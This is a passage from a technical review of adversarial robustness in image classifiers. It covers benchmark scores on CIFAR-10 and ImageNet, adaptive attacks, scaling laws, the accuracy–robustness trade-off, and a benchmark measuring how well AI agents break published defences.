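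The correction followed a complaint from Fort, one of the defence's creators. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that a bug in the original attack let perturbations grow as large as 160/255, twenty times the budget of 8/255. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if every perturbation stays within the budget, which a tester can check by subtracting the original image from the perturbed one. Fort argued that the defence kept "non-trivial robustness" against correctly limited attacks.

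Both sides were partly right. The bug was real and serious, and 11% accuracy is more than an ordinary network usually keeps at this perturbation budget. But the corrected attack still removed most of the claimed robustness and left the defence far below the 44% that the PGD-trained network of 2017 keeps under AutoAttack. The evaluators used only 100 images, but the resulting standard error of about three percentage points is too small to explain the fall from 62%. The 72% networks might do better than the retrained ones, though they share the design that made the earlier attacks less effective.

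The case also bears on proposals to measure robustness without attacks. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, score a network by how closely its input gradient follows the visible structure of the image. Across 38 models, including vision-language models, the score agreed with attack-based rankings on about 84% of pairs of models, using ordinary public images and no information about the models' robustness. Ranking 14 classifiers took 18 seconds, whereas AutoAttack needed 5.4 hours for one large network. The researchers present the method as a first screening, which seems the right use for it, because "Ensemble everything everywhere" had gradients that looked meaningful to people even though its robustness was mostly illusory.

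### AI agents as attackers

If every new defence needs its own attack, testing depends on the few experts with time to write one. AI agents could take over some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025, preprint) is a benchmark that measures how well they do it. An agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return perturbed versions of the images. It breaks the defence if accuracy on the perturbed images is less than half the accuracy on the originals.

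The benchmark has 51 defences in their original research code. To find them, the researchers searched more than 600,000 papers and kept the defences whose code they could get to run. Another 24 come from a Google course, whose authors had rewritten published defences to make them easy to study.

In the preprint's tests, the agent worked through four stages on each defence. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on research code at the time, it got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM then worked on 13 and PGD on 11. Some failures had more to do with software than security, since no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow. Others came from gradient masking. When the gradient existed but gave the attack no useful direction, the agent never solved the problem.

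The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), published later that year, reports better results. Its strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the defences in research code. Claude Opus 4 on its own broke 79% and 30%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many of the exercises, 75%, but only 13% of the research defences, so success on tidy code was a poor predictor of success on research code. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026. The benchmark also counts a defence as broken once an attack cuts its accuracy to half of its clean accuracy. Experts such as Tramèr and colleagues met a higher standard, reducing the accuracy of several defences to nearly zero.

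## More data, larger models and more compute

### CIFAR-10 scores since 2018

AutoAttack makes it possible to compare networks from different years. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the best reported accuracy has risen from 44.0%, for Mądry and colleagues' wide network, to 75.0%. The table follows the main steps between the two, using scores from RobustBench for every row but the last:

| Year | Network | Main change | Clean | AutoAttack |
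|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | PGD training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES loss | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | extra unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | extra photographs and a much larger network | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | stronger random alteration of training images | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
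| 2023 | modified WideResNet-70-16 | changes to the network's design | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated images and a larger network | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2025 | vision transformer | new type of network and longer training | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth in layers and its width relative to a standard residual network. TRADES trains a model on each clean image together with its perturbed version.

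RobustBench also lists an AutoAttack score of 75.28% for a WideResNet-94-16 with an addition called MeanSparse, but this figure is too high. MeanSparse suppresses small variations of an adversarially trained network's internal values around their averages, which also obstructs the gradient. An adaptive attack using an approximate gradient lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% the same network scores without MeanSparse. On an older network, MeanSparse appeared to raise accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but an adaptive attack reduced it to 68.94%. *VanillaBench* still listed 75.28% as the record in July 2026.

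The 98 CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* took from the leaderboard for this budget all date from 2024 or earlier. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported the 2025 result, 74.97%, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, and ran AutoAttack themselves. The figure is plausible because they used a standard transformer and ordinary TRADES training, without the kind of added component that usually masks gradients.

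### Robust overfitting

An ordinary network can usually go on training long after it fits every training image without losing much test accuracy. In adversarial training, by contrast, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but peaks and then falls on test images, often by several percentage points. Rice, Wong and Kolter documented this robust overfitting in 2020. The usual remedy is early stopping, which means periodically testing the network under attack on held-out images and keeping the weights that did best.

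Accuracy under attack can peak well before training ends. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) trained networks for 150 epochs (passes through the training set) and measured accuracy under attack every five epochs. With seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10, the best weights appeared after 6.4 hours of a 9.1-hour run on two processors, and after 1.3 hours of a 3.0-hour run on eight. On a ten-class version of ImageNet, they appeared after 2.6 hours of a 38.8-hour run.

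Early stopping may also account for much of the first gain in the table, which seemed to come from a new loss. Rice, Wong and Kolter's early-stopped network scores 53.4% on the leaderboard, slightly more than the first TRADES network, although it is also twice as wide.

Robust overfitting suggests that 50,000 images are too few for this task. A large network can learn to resist perturbations of each training image without learning a rule that works for new images.

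### Unlabelled and generated images

The obvious remedy is to add more training images, and not all of them need human labels. A developer can train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, use it to label a large collection of other photographs, and then run adversarial training on both sets. Some of the labels will be wrong, but much of what a robust network has to learn is to give the same output throughout the box around each image, and it can learn this without correct labels.

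The leaderboard has several entries for WideResNet-70-16, which help separate the effect of data from that of network size. Trained on CIFAR-10 alone, this network reached 57.1% in 2020. The same research group reached 65.9% with extra photographs, and 66.1% a year later with 100 million generated images instead. In 2023, 50 million images from a better generator raised this to 70.7%. Larger networks also scored higher when trained with the same 100 million generated images: a small residual network scored 58.5%, WideResNet-28-10 scored 63.4% and WideResNet-70-16 scored 66.1%. Even the small network's score was above the 57.1% that WideResNet-70-16 reached on CIFAR-10 alone.

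The generators are mostly diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures step by step. They help even though they learn from CIFAR-10's own training images and so add hardly any outside information. They give the classifier a practically endless supply of plausible new pictures between and around the originals, which makes memorising individual images much less useful.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect by varying the share of generated images while keeping the network and the length of training fixed:

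| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 73.5% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Real images add very little once there are enough generated ones. Wu and colleagues used no early stopping and tested the final weights. Longer training kept improving accuracy under AutoAttack. Their smaller transformer rose from 71.3% after 2,000 epochs to 72.5% after 6,000, and the larger one rose from 72.2% after 2,000 epochs to 75.0% after 10,000. With a pool of 50 million generated images, robust overfitting was no longer the main obstacle.

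### Why PGD training takes so much computation

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measure compute in forward passes, each of which computes the network's output for a batch of images. Ordinary training takes the equivalent of about three forward passes per batch, one for the output and two for the gradient with respect to the weights.

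Their adversarial training uses ten steps of PGD. Each step needs a forward pass and a gradient with respect to the image only, which takes about as much compute as another forward pass, so ten steps take the equivalent of 20 passes. TRADES adds one pass to get the clean image's output for the attack and two to compute the training loss. The gradient with respect to the weights takes the equivalent of four more, because it covers both the clean and the perturbed batch. The total is 27 passes per batch, nine times the work of ordinary training.

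Measured training times agree with this count. On two processors, Goodwin and colleagues needed 1.2 hours for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 9.1 hours for training with seven-step PGD. On their reduced version of ImageNet, the times were 17.7 and 127.5 hours.

### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Two methods from 2019 and 2020 remove most of this extra work. "Free" adversarial training computes the gradients for the weights and the perturbation in one backward pass and updates both together. It repeats each batch several times to let the perturbation develop, and reduces the number of epochs by the same factor. "Fast" adversarial training returns to FGSM but starts from a random point within the perturbation budget, as PGD does. Goodwin and colleagues adapted "fast" training to ℓ2 perturbations, and their CIFAR-10 run took 2.9 hours instead of 9.1.

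FGSM training had left Mądry and colleagues' networks with no accuracy under PGD. Starting FGSM from a random perturbation often prevents this, but not reliably. Accuracy under PGD may rise normally for many epochs and then drop to almost zero, sometimes within a single epoch, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or improves. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Unlike robust overfitting, it is sudden and affects the training images as well as the test images. Developers who monitor training with FGSM alone will not notice it, so they usually also run PGD on a few images at regular intervals and return to earlier weights if accuracy collapses.

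Single-step training works fairly well when it does not collapse. Two fast-trained networks on the leaderboard, both small residual networks, reach 43.2% and 43.9% on CIFAR-10, about the same as Mądry's much larger network. Goodwin and colleagues found that their single-step networks were more accurate than their seven-step ones under small perturbations and less accurate under large ones. However, they tested the best weights from each run, so their comparison would not show a collapse later in training.

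### ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues had gained no robustness from many-step training on ImageNet in 2016. It has since become routine, although scores remain well below those on CIFAR-10 even with half the perturbation budget. The ImageNet table that Croce and colleagues maintain gives these AutoAttack results at 4/255:

| Year | Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.5% | 0.0% |
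| 2019 | ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| 2020 | ResNet-50, fast single-step training | 55.6% | 26.2% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.5% | 38.1% |
| 2022 | XCiT-L12 transformer | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-L with a modified first stage | 77.0% | 57.7% |
| 2023 | Swin-L transformer | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| 2023 | Swin-L transformer, with a different training method | 78.6% | 59.7% |

ImageNet's thousand classes are probably part of the reason. CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. With the same method and budget, a WideResNet-70-16 scores 70.7% on CIFAR-10 but only 42.7% on CIFAR-100.

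Much of the progress on ImageNet has come from better training, not just from new types of network. The table lists the Swin-B transformer with robust accuracies of 38.3%, 55.9% and 56.2%, depending on who trained it. The lowest figure comes from *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), which saved time by training for only ten epochs with five-step PGD. The paper itself reported 38.6%, then a record for ImageNet. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) saved computation on the attack instead. Its largest network at first reached only 43.8%, less than a smaller model. Training with two steps of FGSM raised this to 47.6%, nine points above the ten-epoch Swin-B, which was trained with more attack steps.

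### Scaling laws for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated whether robustness on CIFAR-10 depends only on scale. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on generated images from seven sources. They used 5, 10, 30, 70 or 100 million images from each of the four sources that had 100 million, and up to 30 million from each of the other three. Nearly every image appeared only once in a run, so that the results would reflect the value of new images rather than repetition.

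They rated each source by its Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images inside a separate network. Lower is better, and their sources ranged from 35.5 to 1.65. They then fitted a formula of a kind already in use for language models:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the loss on test images, N the number of weights and D the number of training images. The loss combines errors on clean and perturbed images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E, the loss that no amount of scaling removes. For real generators, B and E also depend on image quality: E is multiplied by (1 + FID)^0.16. The form above applies to an imaginary generator with an FID of zero.

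The fit gave A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Progress is slow because the exponents are small. Halving the first term requires 2^(1/0.24), or about 18, times as many weights, and halving the second requires about 20 times as many images. Since compute is proportional to the product of N and D, halving both terms takes roughly 370 times as much computation.

The formula can also be used to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and training data. The previous record-holder, WideResNet-70-16, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for WideResNet-70-16. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples, some of them repeats, and reached 73.71%. A network trained without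 any real images reached 71.7%.

Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss to accuracy by fitting a straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, where L is the loss. At the loss floor of 0.48, this gives 89.8%, hence the predicted ceiling near 90%. They estimate that people also classify only about 90% of the perturbed images correctly. They calculate that, even with unlimited perfect data, a network would need about 10³⁰ training operations to match this, which would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

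### How far to trust the extrapolation

The formula extrapolates well over short distances. It predicted the loss on two sets of generated images that were not used in the fit. The record network is a harder test because its training took about six times as much computation as the largest run used in the fit. For a network of that size, trained on 500 million samples with an FID of 1.65, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 73.7% under PGD. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, which usually gives results about one point lower than this PGD test, so the prediction was only about one point too low.

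Training with 10³⁰ operations would take about four billion times the computation of that largest fitted run. With the published constants, the best use of this computation would be to train a network of nearly three trillion weights on 45 trillion distinct CIFAR-10 images. The formula predicts that this network would reach 88.7% accuracy. Its limit with infinite computation is 89.8%, slightly below the estimated human accuracy of 90.46%. Near this limit, a tiny change in the target accuracy greatly changes the required computation, so the 10³⁰ figure could easily be wrong by several powers of ten.

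The estimated accuracy ceiling depends on choices in the analysis. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three formulas to their results, two of which include a floor on the loss. For 10²⁵ operations with one of the best real generators, the formula without a floor predicts a loss of 0.50, and the other two predict 0.61 and 0.63. Their line for converting loss to accuracy puts these at about 88%, 80% and 79%. With perfect data, the two floors are 0.48 and 0.52, which correspond to accuracy ceilings of 90% and 87%. No perfect generator exists, and with the best one they had, the main formula's ceiling is about 84%.

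All the fitted networks were WideResNets trained with the same method. Wu and colleagues' transformer has since beaten the record by 1.3 points, and the fitted constants may not apply to its design. Bartoldson and colleagues call for tests on other datasets and networks, and for more efficient training methods. Their experiments support the narrower prediction that scaling up the current method will bring small gains for rapidly increasing compute, but they are weak evidence for a limit on every future method.

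### Ordinary training on very large datasets

If more images help adversarial training so much, enough of them might make it unnecessary. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images without adversarial training. They altered ImageNet pictures in six ways, including random changes of colour and contrast, overlaid geometric patterns, added objects, and blur and other common corruptions, then averaged the attack success rates for each model.

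Each tenfold increase in training data was associated with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in this average. But larger datasets usually go with larger models, and when Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of ten times more data shrank to 0.46 points, compared with 12.5 points for a model ten times as large. By that estimate, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower the success rate by only about two points. The choice of images may matter more than their number. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had an average attack success rate of 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as much data came close to that rate but did not improve on it.

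These results concern visible changes made without any knowledge of the model. Zimmerli and colleagues ran no gradient attacks, leaving them to future work, so their trends do not measure robust accuracy within a small ℓ∞ budget. A network can do much better on one kind of robustness than on the other. Croce and colleagues give an example with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network, whose accuracy under AutoAttack is zero, classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly.

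## What robust training costs in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unmodified images. Papers on robust networks report this clean accuracy but rarely include the same network's accuracy after ordinary training, so readers cannot tell how much adversarial training lowered it. *VanillaBench* estimated the reduction for 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard.

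### The measured loss

The benchmark subtracts each robust model's clean accuracy from the published accuracy of an undefended network with the same architecture. It has a baseline for 184 of the models, but only 90 are exact matches. Nobody had published an undefended accuracy for the architectures of the other 94, so the benchmark uses a related network. For example, WideResNet-40-8 stands in for the deeper and wider WideResNet-70-16.

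| Dataset and budget | Models matched | Mean loss (points) | Mean loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 96 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

The median baseline accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 96%. A drop of 7.6 points from there nearly triples the number of errors, from 4 per hundred images to 11.6.

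The 17.5-point drop in accuracy for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. *VanillaBench* lists one model with 75.13% clean accuracy as 20.21 points below its stand-in. This implies a baseline of 95.34%, exactly the figure it gives for the same stand-in on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. WideResNet-28-10 scores only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the model's drop 5.6 points. The average over exact matches is more reliable, though it comes from only ten models.

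On ImageNet, the benchmark may instead understate the accuracy lost to robust training. When it takes baselines from a standard library of trained networks, it uses the library's original weights rather than the later, more accurate ones.

Comparisons within one laboratory avoid most of these problems. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) trained the same WideResNet-34-10 architecture on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and with PGD training. Accuracy on unperturbed images was 95.29% with ordinary training and 85.49% with PGD training, a loss of 9.8 points.

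### A problem with no accurate and robust classifier

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that some of this loss may be unavoidable. They built a classification problem in which the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Many weak features, say 10,000, each have a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1.

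A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that predicts the sign of this average is right about 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. Their average then has mean −0.03y, and the classifier is right only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

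Every classifier faces this conflict, however it combines the features. On some inputs, the strong feature indicates one class while the weak features follow the pattern of the other. Without an attack, these are the 5% of examples whose strong feature is wrong, but under attack they are the 95% whose strong feature is right, because the attack makes the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. A classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, so following the strong feature on these inputs raises its accuracy under attack and lowers its accuracy without one.

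Since 95/5 = 19, robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the error rate on clean data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. This limit holds for every classifier, including one built with perfect knowledge of the distribution, so more training data would not raise it.

The theorem applies to photographs only if they resemble this artificial problem. Tsipras and colleagues found some similarity in MNIST, where an ordinary linear classifier gave weight to pixels only weakly related to the label and a robust one ignored them. They also found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full datasets. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still lists their argument among the main explanations of the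 drop in accuracy, along with later experiments on predictive but fragile features in real images.

### TRADES and the weight β

Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES to let developers choose how much clean accuracy to give up. They started by dividing the errors under attack into two groups. Either the classifier already gets the unmodified image wrong, or it gets that image right but some perturbation within the budget changes the answer. No image belongs to both groups, so

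robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. One TRADES network had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Its natural error was therefore 15.08% and its measured boundary error was 28.31%, which add up to a robust error of 43.39%.

The equation alone does not imply a trade-off, because both terms could be zero. Zhang and colleagues gave an example where they cannot both be zero. Points lie evenly along a line, and the correct label switches every ε. A classifier that follows every switch makes no natural errors, but its robust error is 100% because each point is within ε of a boundary. By contrast, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its answer.

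Counts of errors have no useful gradient, so TRADES replaces both terms with losses that do. It minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + β·max L(f(x), f(x + δ)),

where f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities and the maximum is over perturbations within the budget. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second compares the outputs for the clean and perturbed images and does not use the label, whereas standard PGD training compares the perturbed image's output with the correct label. Developers usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal. Its gradient is also zero at the clean image, so the attack begins by adding a little random noise.

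Raising β makes the network keep its output more constant around each image, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Zhang and colleagues, who wrote β as 1/λ, measured the effect with a small residual network on CIFAR-10:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and increases robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but increases robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by just 0.25 points.

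These results show a trade-off for only one network, one training set and one method, so other methods may not face it.

### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. If two images of different classes were less than 2ε apart, their boxes of permitted perturbations would overlap, and no classifier could label every point in both boxes correctly. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212 between training images and 0.220 from a test image to a training image, well above the 0.062 below which the boxes overlap. Images of different classes were also more than 2ε apart in MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a reduced version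 of ImageNet, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy pictures.

They then proved that a perfect classifier exists whenever all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart. This classifier measures the distance from an input to every class and chooses the nearest. An unmodified image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. After a perturbation smaller than r, the image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier makes the same choice. If the CIFAR-10 distances held for all possible images, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

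Distances within a finite sample are weak evidence about all possible images of a class. Two different pictures almost always differ by more than 0.06 in at least one of 3,072 values, whatever their labels. A sample from the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though no classifier for that problem is both accurate and robust. Among 50,000 examples, the closest two from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, and the test requires only 0.12. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution. The distances do rule out one simple explanation for the lost accuracy, that the perturbation boxes of images from different classes overlap in these datasets.

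Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, studied two-class problems with no restriction on the shape of the classifier. They proved that, under certain conditions on the data, the best robust classifier's decision boundary stays close to that of the most accurate classifier. The distance between them is at most proportional to ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners.

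This bound limits the distance between the two boundaries, but the accuracy lost also depends on how many images lie between them. The version for finite training sets holds only if the number of examples grows at least as fast as (1/ε) to the power 1.5d, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 at the usual ε, that is more than 10⁶⁹⁰⁰ examples, ignoring constants. Morris and colleagues describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as a result about linear classifiers, but it covers all classifiers. The two results are compatible because Tsipras and colleagues consider an attacker strong enough to reverse the weak features, while Morris and colleagues describe how the boundary moves as ε shrinks in a fixed problem.

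### A shortage of training examples

Current training may fail to find a good robust classifier, even if one exists, because 50,000 images are too few. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* shows how this can happen in a two-class problem where the examples of each class scatter around a centre and the two centres are opposite each other. For a suitable amount of scatter, one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error on clean data. Reaching 1% error under attack with a fixed perturbation budget requires a number of examples that grows roughly as √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. With substantially fewer examples, no learning method does much better than guessing under attack. With enough examples, a single linear classifier is both accurate and robust, so the trade-off in this problem disappears.

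The paper found a similar pattern on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. As the training set grew, clean accuracy stopped improving much sooner than robust accuracy did.

Yang and colleagues' networks also showed signs of having too little training data. On CIFAR-10, their PGD-trained network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images. Under attack, its accuracy was 93.5% on training images and 43.5% on test images. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, helped most on SVHN, where it raised a TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. Because dropout improved both, an unavoidable conflict between clean and robust accuracy cannot explain the loss it recovered.

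The leaderboard provides similar but less direct evidence. Several of its highest-ranked CIFAR-10 networks were trained on generated images. In *VanillaBench*, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ budget average 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 87.5% for all 98 models. The top networks also tend to be larger, so extra data may not explain the whole difference.

On CIFAR-10, the measurements suggest that at least part of the loss comes from having too few training examples. They cannot show how much of the loss unlimited data would remove, and the cause that Tsipras and colleagues proposed could still explain any remaining loss. The evidence is thinner for ImageNet, where robust models still lose 8.5 points on average after training on more than a million images.

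*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) adapts TRADES to unlabelled images by using an ordinary classifier's output as the target. The robust classifier learns to match that output on both the clean image and its perturbed version, so it can gain some of the ordinary classifier's accuracy.

### Combining two networks

Another way to recover accuracy is to run the ordinary network alongside a robust one. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines the two networks' class probabilities without retraining either. The method relies on the tendency of robust networks to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack.

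The ordinary network assigns all its probability to one class, while the robust network spreads its probability across classes. If the ordinary network has a weight of 0.4 and the robust network 0.6, the ordinary network can change the robust network's answer only when the robust network's top class leads the ordinary network's choice by less than 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, in probability. When the robust network misclassifies a clean image, its lead is usually small enough for the ordinary network to correct the mistake. When the robust network still classifies an attacked image confidently, its lead is too large for the ordinary network's error to change the result. Bai and colleagues also transform the robust network's scores to widen the difference between confident and unconfident answers.

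On CIFAR-100, the combination was 7.86 percentage points more accurate on clean images than the best single robust network, and only 0.87 points less accurate under a version of AutoAttack adapted to the defence. It made 28.5% fewer errors on clean CIFAR-10 images and 12.1% fewer on clean ImageNet images, but 4.7% and 2.6% more errors under attack.

The ordinary networks in these tests were trained on extra data, which accounts for some of the improvement. Bai and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using two TRADES networks with β = 0 and β = 6. Mixing them gave better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than training new networks with β values in between. A single TRADES network as large as the pair did no better than the original. Mixing can therefore recover at least part of the accuracy that a single network loses as β rises, but it requires running a second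 network on every image.

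## Why the perturbations exist

Researchers do not agree on why adversarial perturbations exist. A good explanation would have to account for why random noise is harmless, why adversarial examples transfer between separately trained networks, and why adversarial training removes much of the weakness without any change to a network's design. Szegedy and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" but did not explain why they exist. Later accounts attribute them to the linearity of networks, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the training images, or the way networks store information.

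### Linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the perturbations to linearity, which lets thousands of tiny changes add up to a large change in a network's score. They also used linearity to explain transfer, arguing that separately trained networks all come close to the same linear function. If they are right, the gradient should stay roughly constant between an image and its adversarial example.

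Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this on piecewise-linear networks, such as those built from ReLU. The gradient is constant within each linear piece and changes only where a neuron switches on or off. Their algorithm finds every such switch along a straight line between two images. It first computes where the input to each first-layer neuron crosses zero. If an input goes from −1 to 3 along the line, for example, it crosses zero a quarter of the way along. The algorithm then treats each segment between crossings as a new line for the next layer.

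Sotoudeh and Thakur drew lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images to FGSM versions that the network misclassified, and compared them with lines to randomly perturbed versions at the same distance. The lines to adversarial examples passed through many linear pieces of the network's function. On one of the two datasets, they crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as the random lines, with an interquartile range of 0.99 to 1.76. Many pieces with similar slopes could still add up to a nearly linear function, so the researchers also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The gradients differed by more than 250% on average.

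Adversarial training also made networks both more robust and more linear, whereas a theory of excessive linearity suggests that more robust networks should be less linear. Lines of the same length crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces in networks trained with PGD or with DiffAI, which trains for provable robustness.

Even linear classifiers do not always behave as the theory predicts. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) reports that Tanay and Griffin built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples and showed that adding input dimensions does not make the problem worse. One can see why by enlarging a picture so that each pixel becomes a block of four, and copying the classifier's weights to match. The same change to every pixel now shifts the score four times as far, but the picture's own score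 is also four times as large.

Together, these results are strong evidence against the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. They don't rule out the weaker claim that networks are linear enough for FGSM to work, since FGSM only has to increase the loss overall and can do so even when much of the gradient changes along the way.

### High-dimensional geometry

Some researchers have argued that any classifier is bound to be vulnerable if its inputs have enough dimensions. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) and several other papers base this argument on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, almost every point lies close to any region that is not extremely small, and the region where a classifier makes errors may be large enough for this to apply.

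The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, gives a simple version. Suppose that pictures of dogs follow a standard normal distribution, so each of their values varies independently around the average dog picture with a standard deviation of 1. If a classifier mislabels a share Φ(a) of these pictures, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then at least a share Φ(a + ε) lie within an ℓ2 distance ε of a mislabeled point. For an error rate of 1%, a is −2.33, so a perturbation of length 4.65 is enough to reach a mislabeled point from at least 99% of the pictures. With 150,528 values, a typical picture is about 388 from the average, so the perturbation is 1.2% of that distance.

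The theorem holds for every classifier, including people. Even if people misread only one dog picture in a billion, half of all dog pictures would lie within a distance of 6 of one they would misread. That distance is about 1.5% of a picture's typical distance from the average. Yet perturbations that fool networks hardly affect people. As Trusov and colleagues argue, this proves that a robust way to classify photographs exists.

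The most likely explanation is that photographs do not meet the theorem's assumption. Neighbouring pixels vary together, so most of the variation lies in far fewer directions than there are pixel values. If dog pictures varied in only 20 directions, a typical one would be about 4.5 from the average, and the perturbation of 4.65 would be slightly more than that distance.

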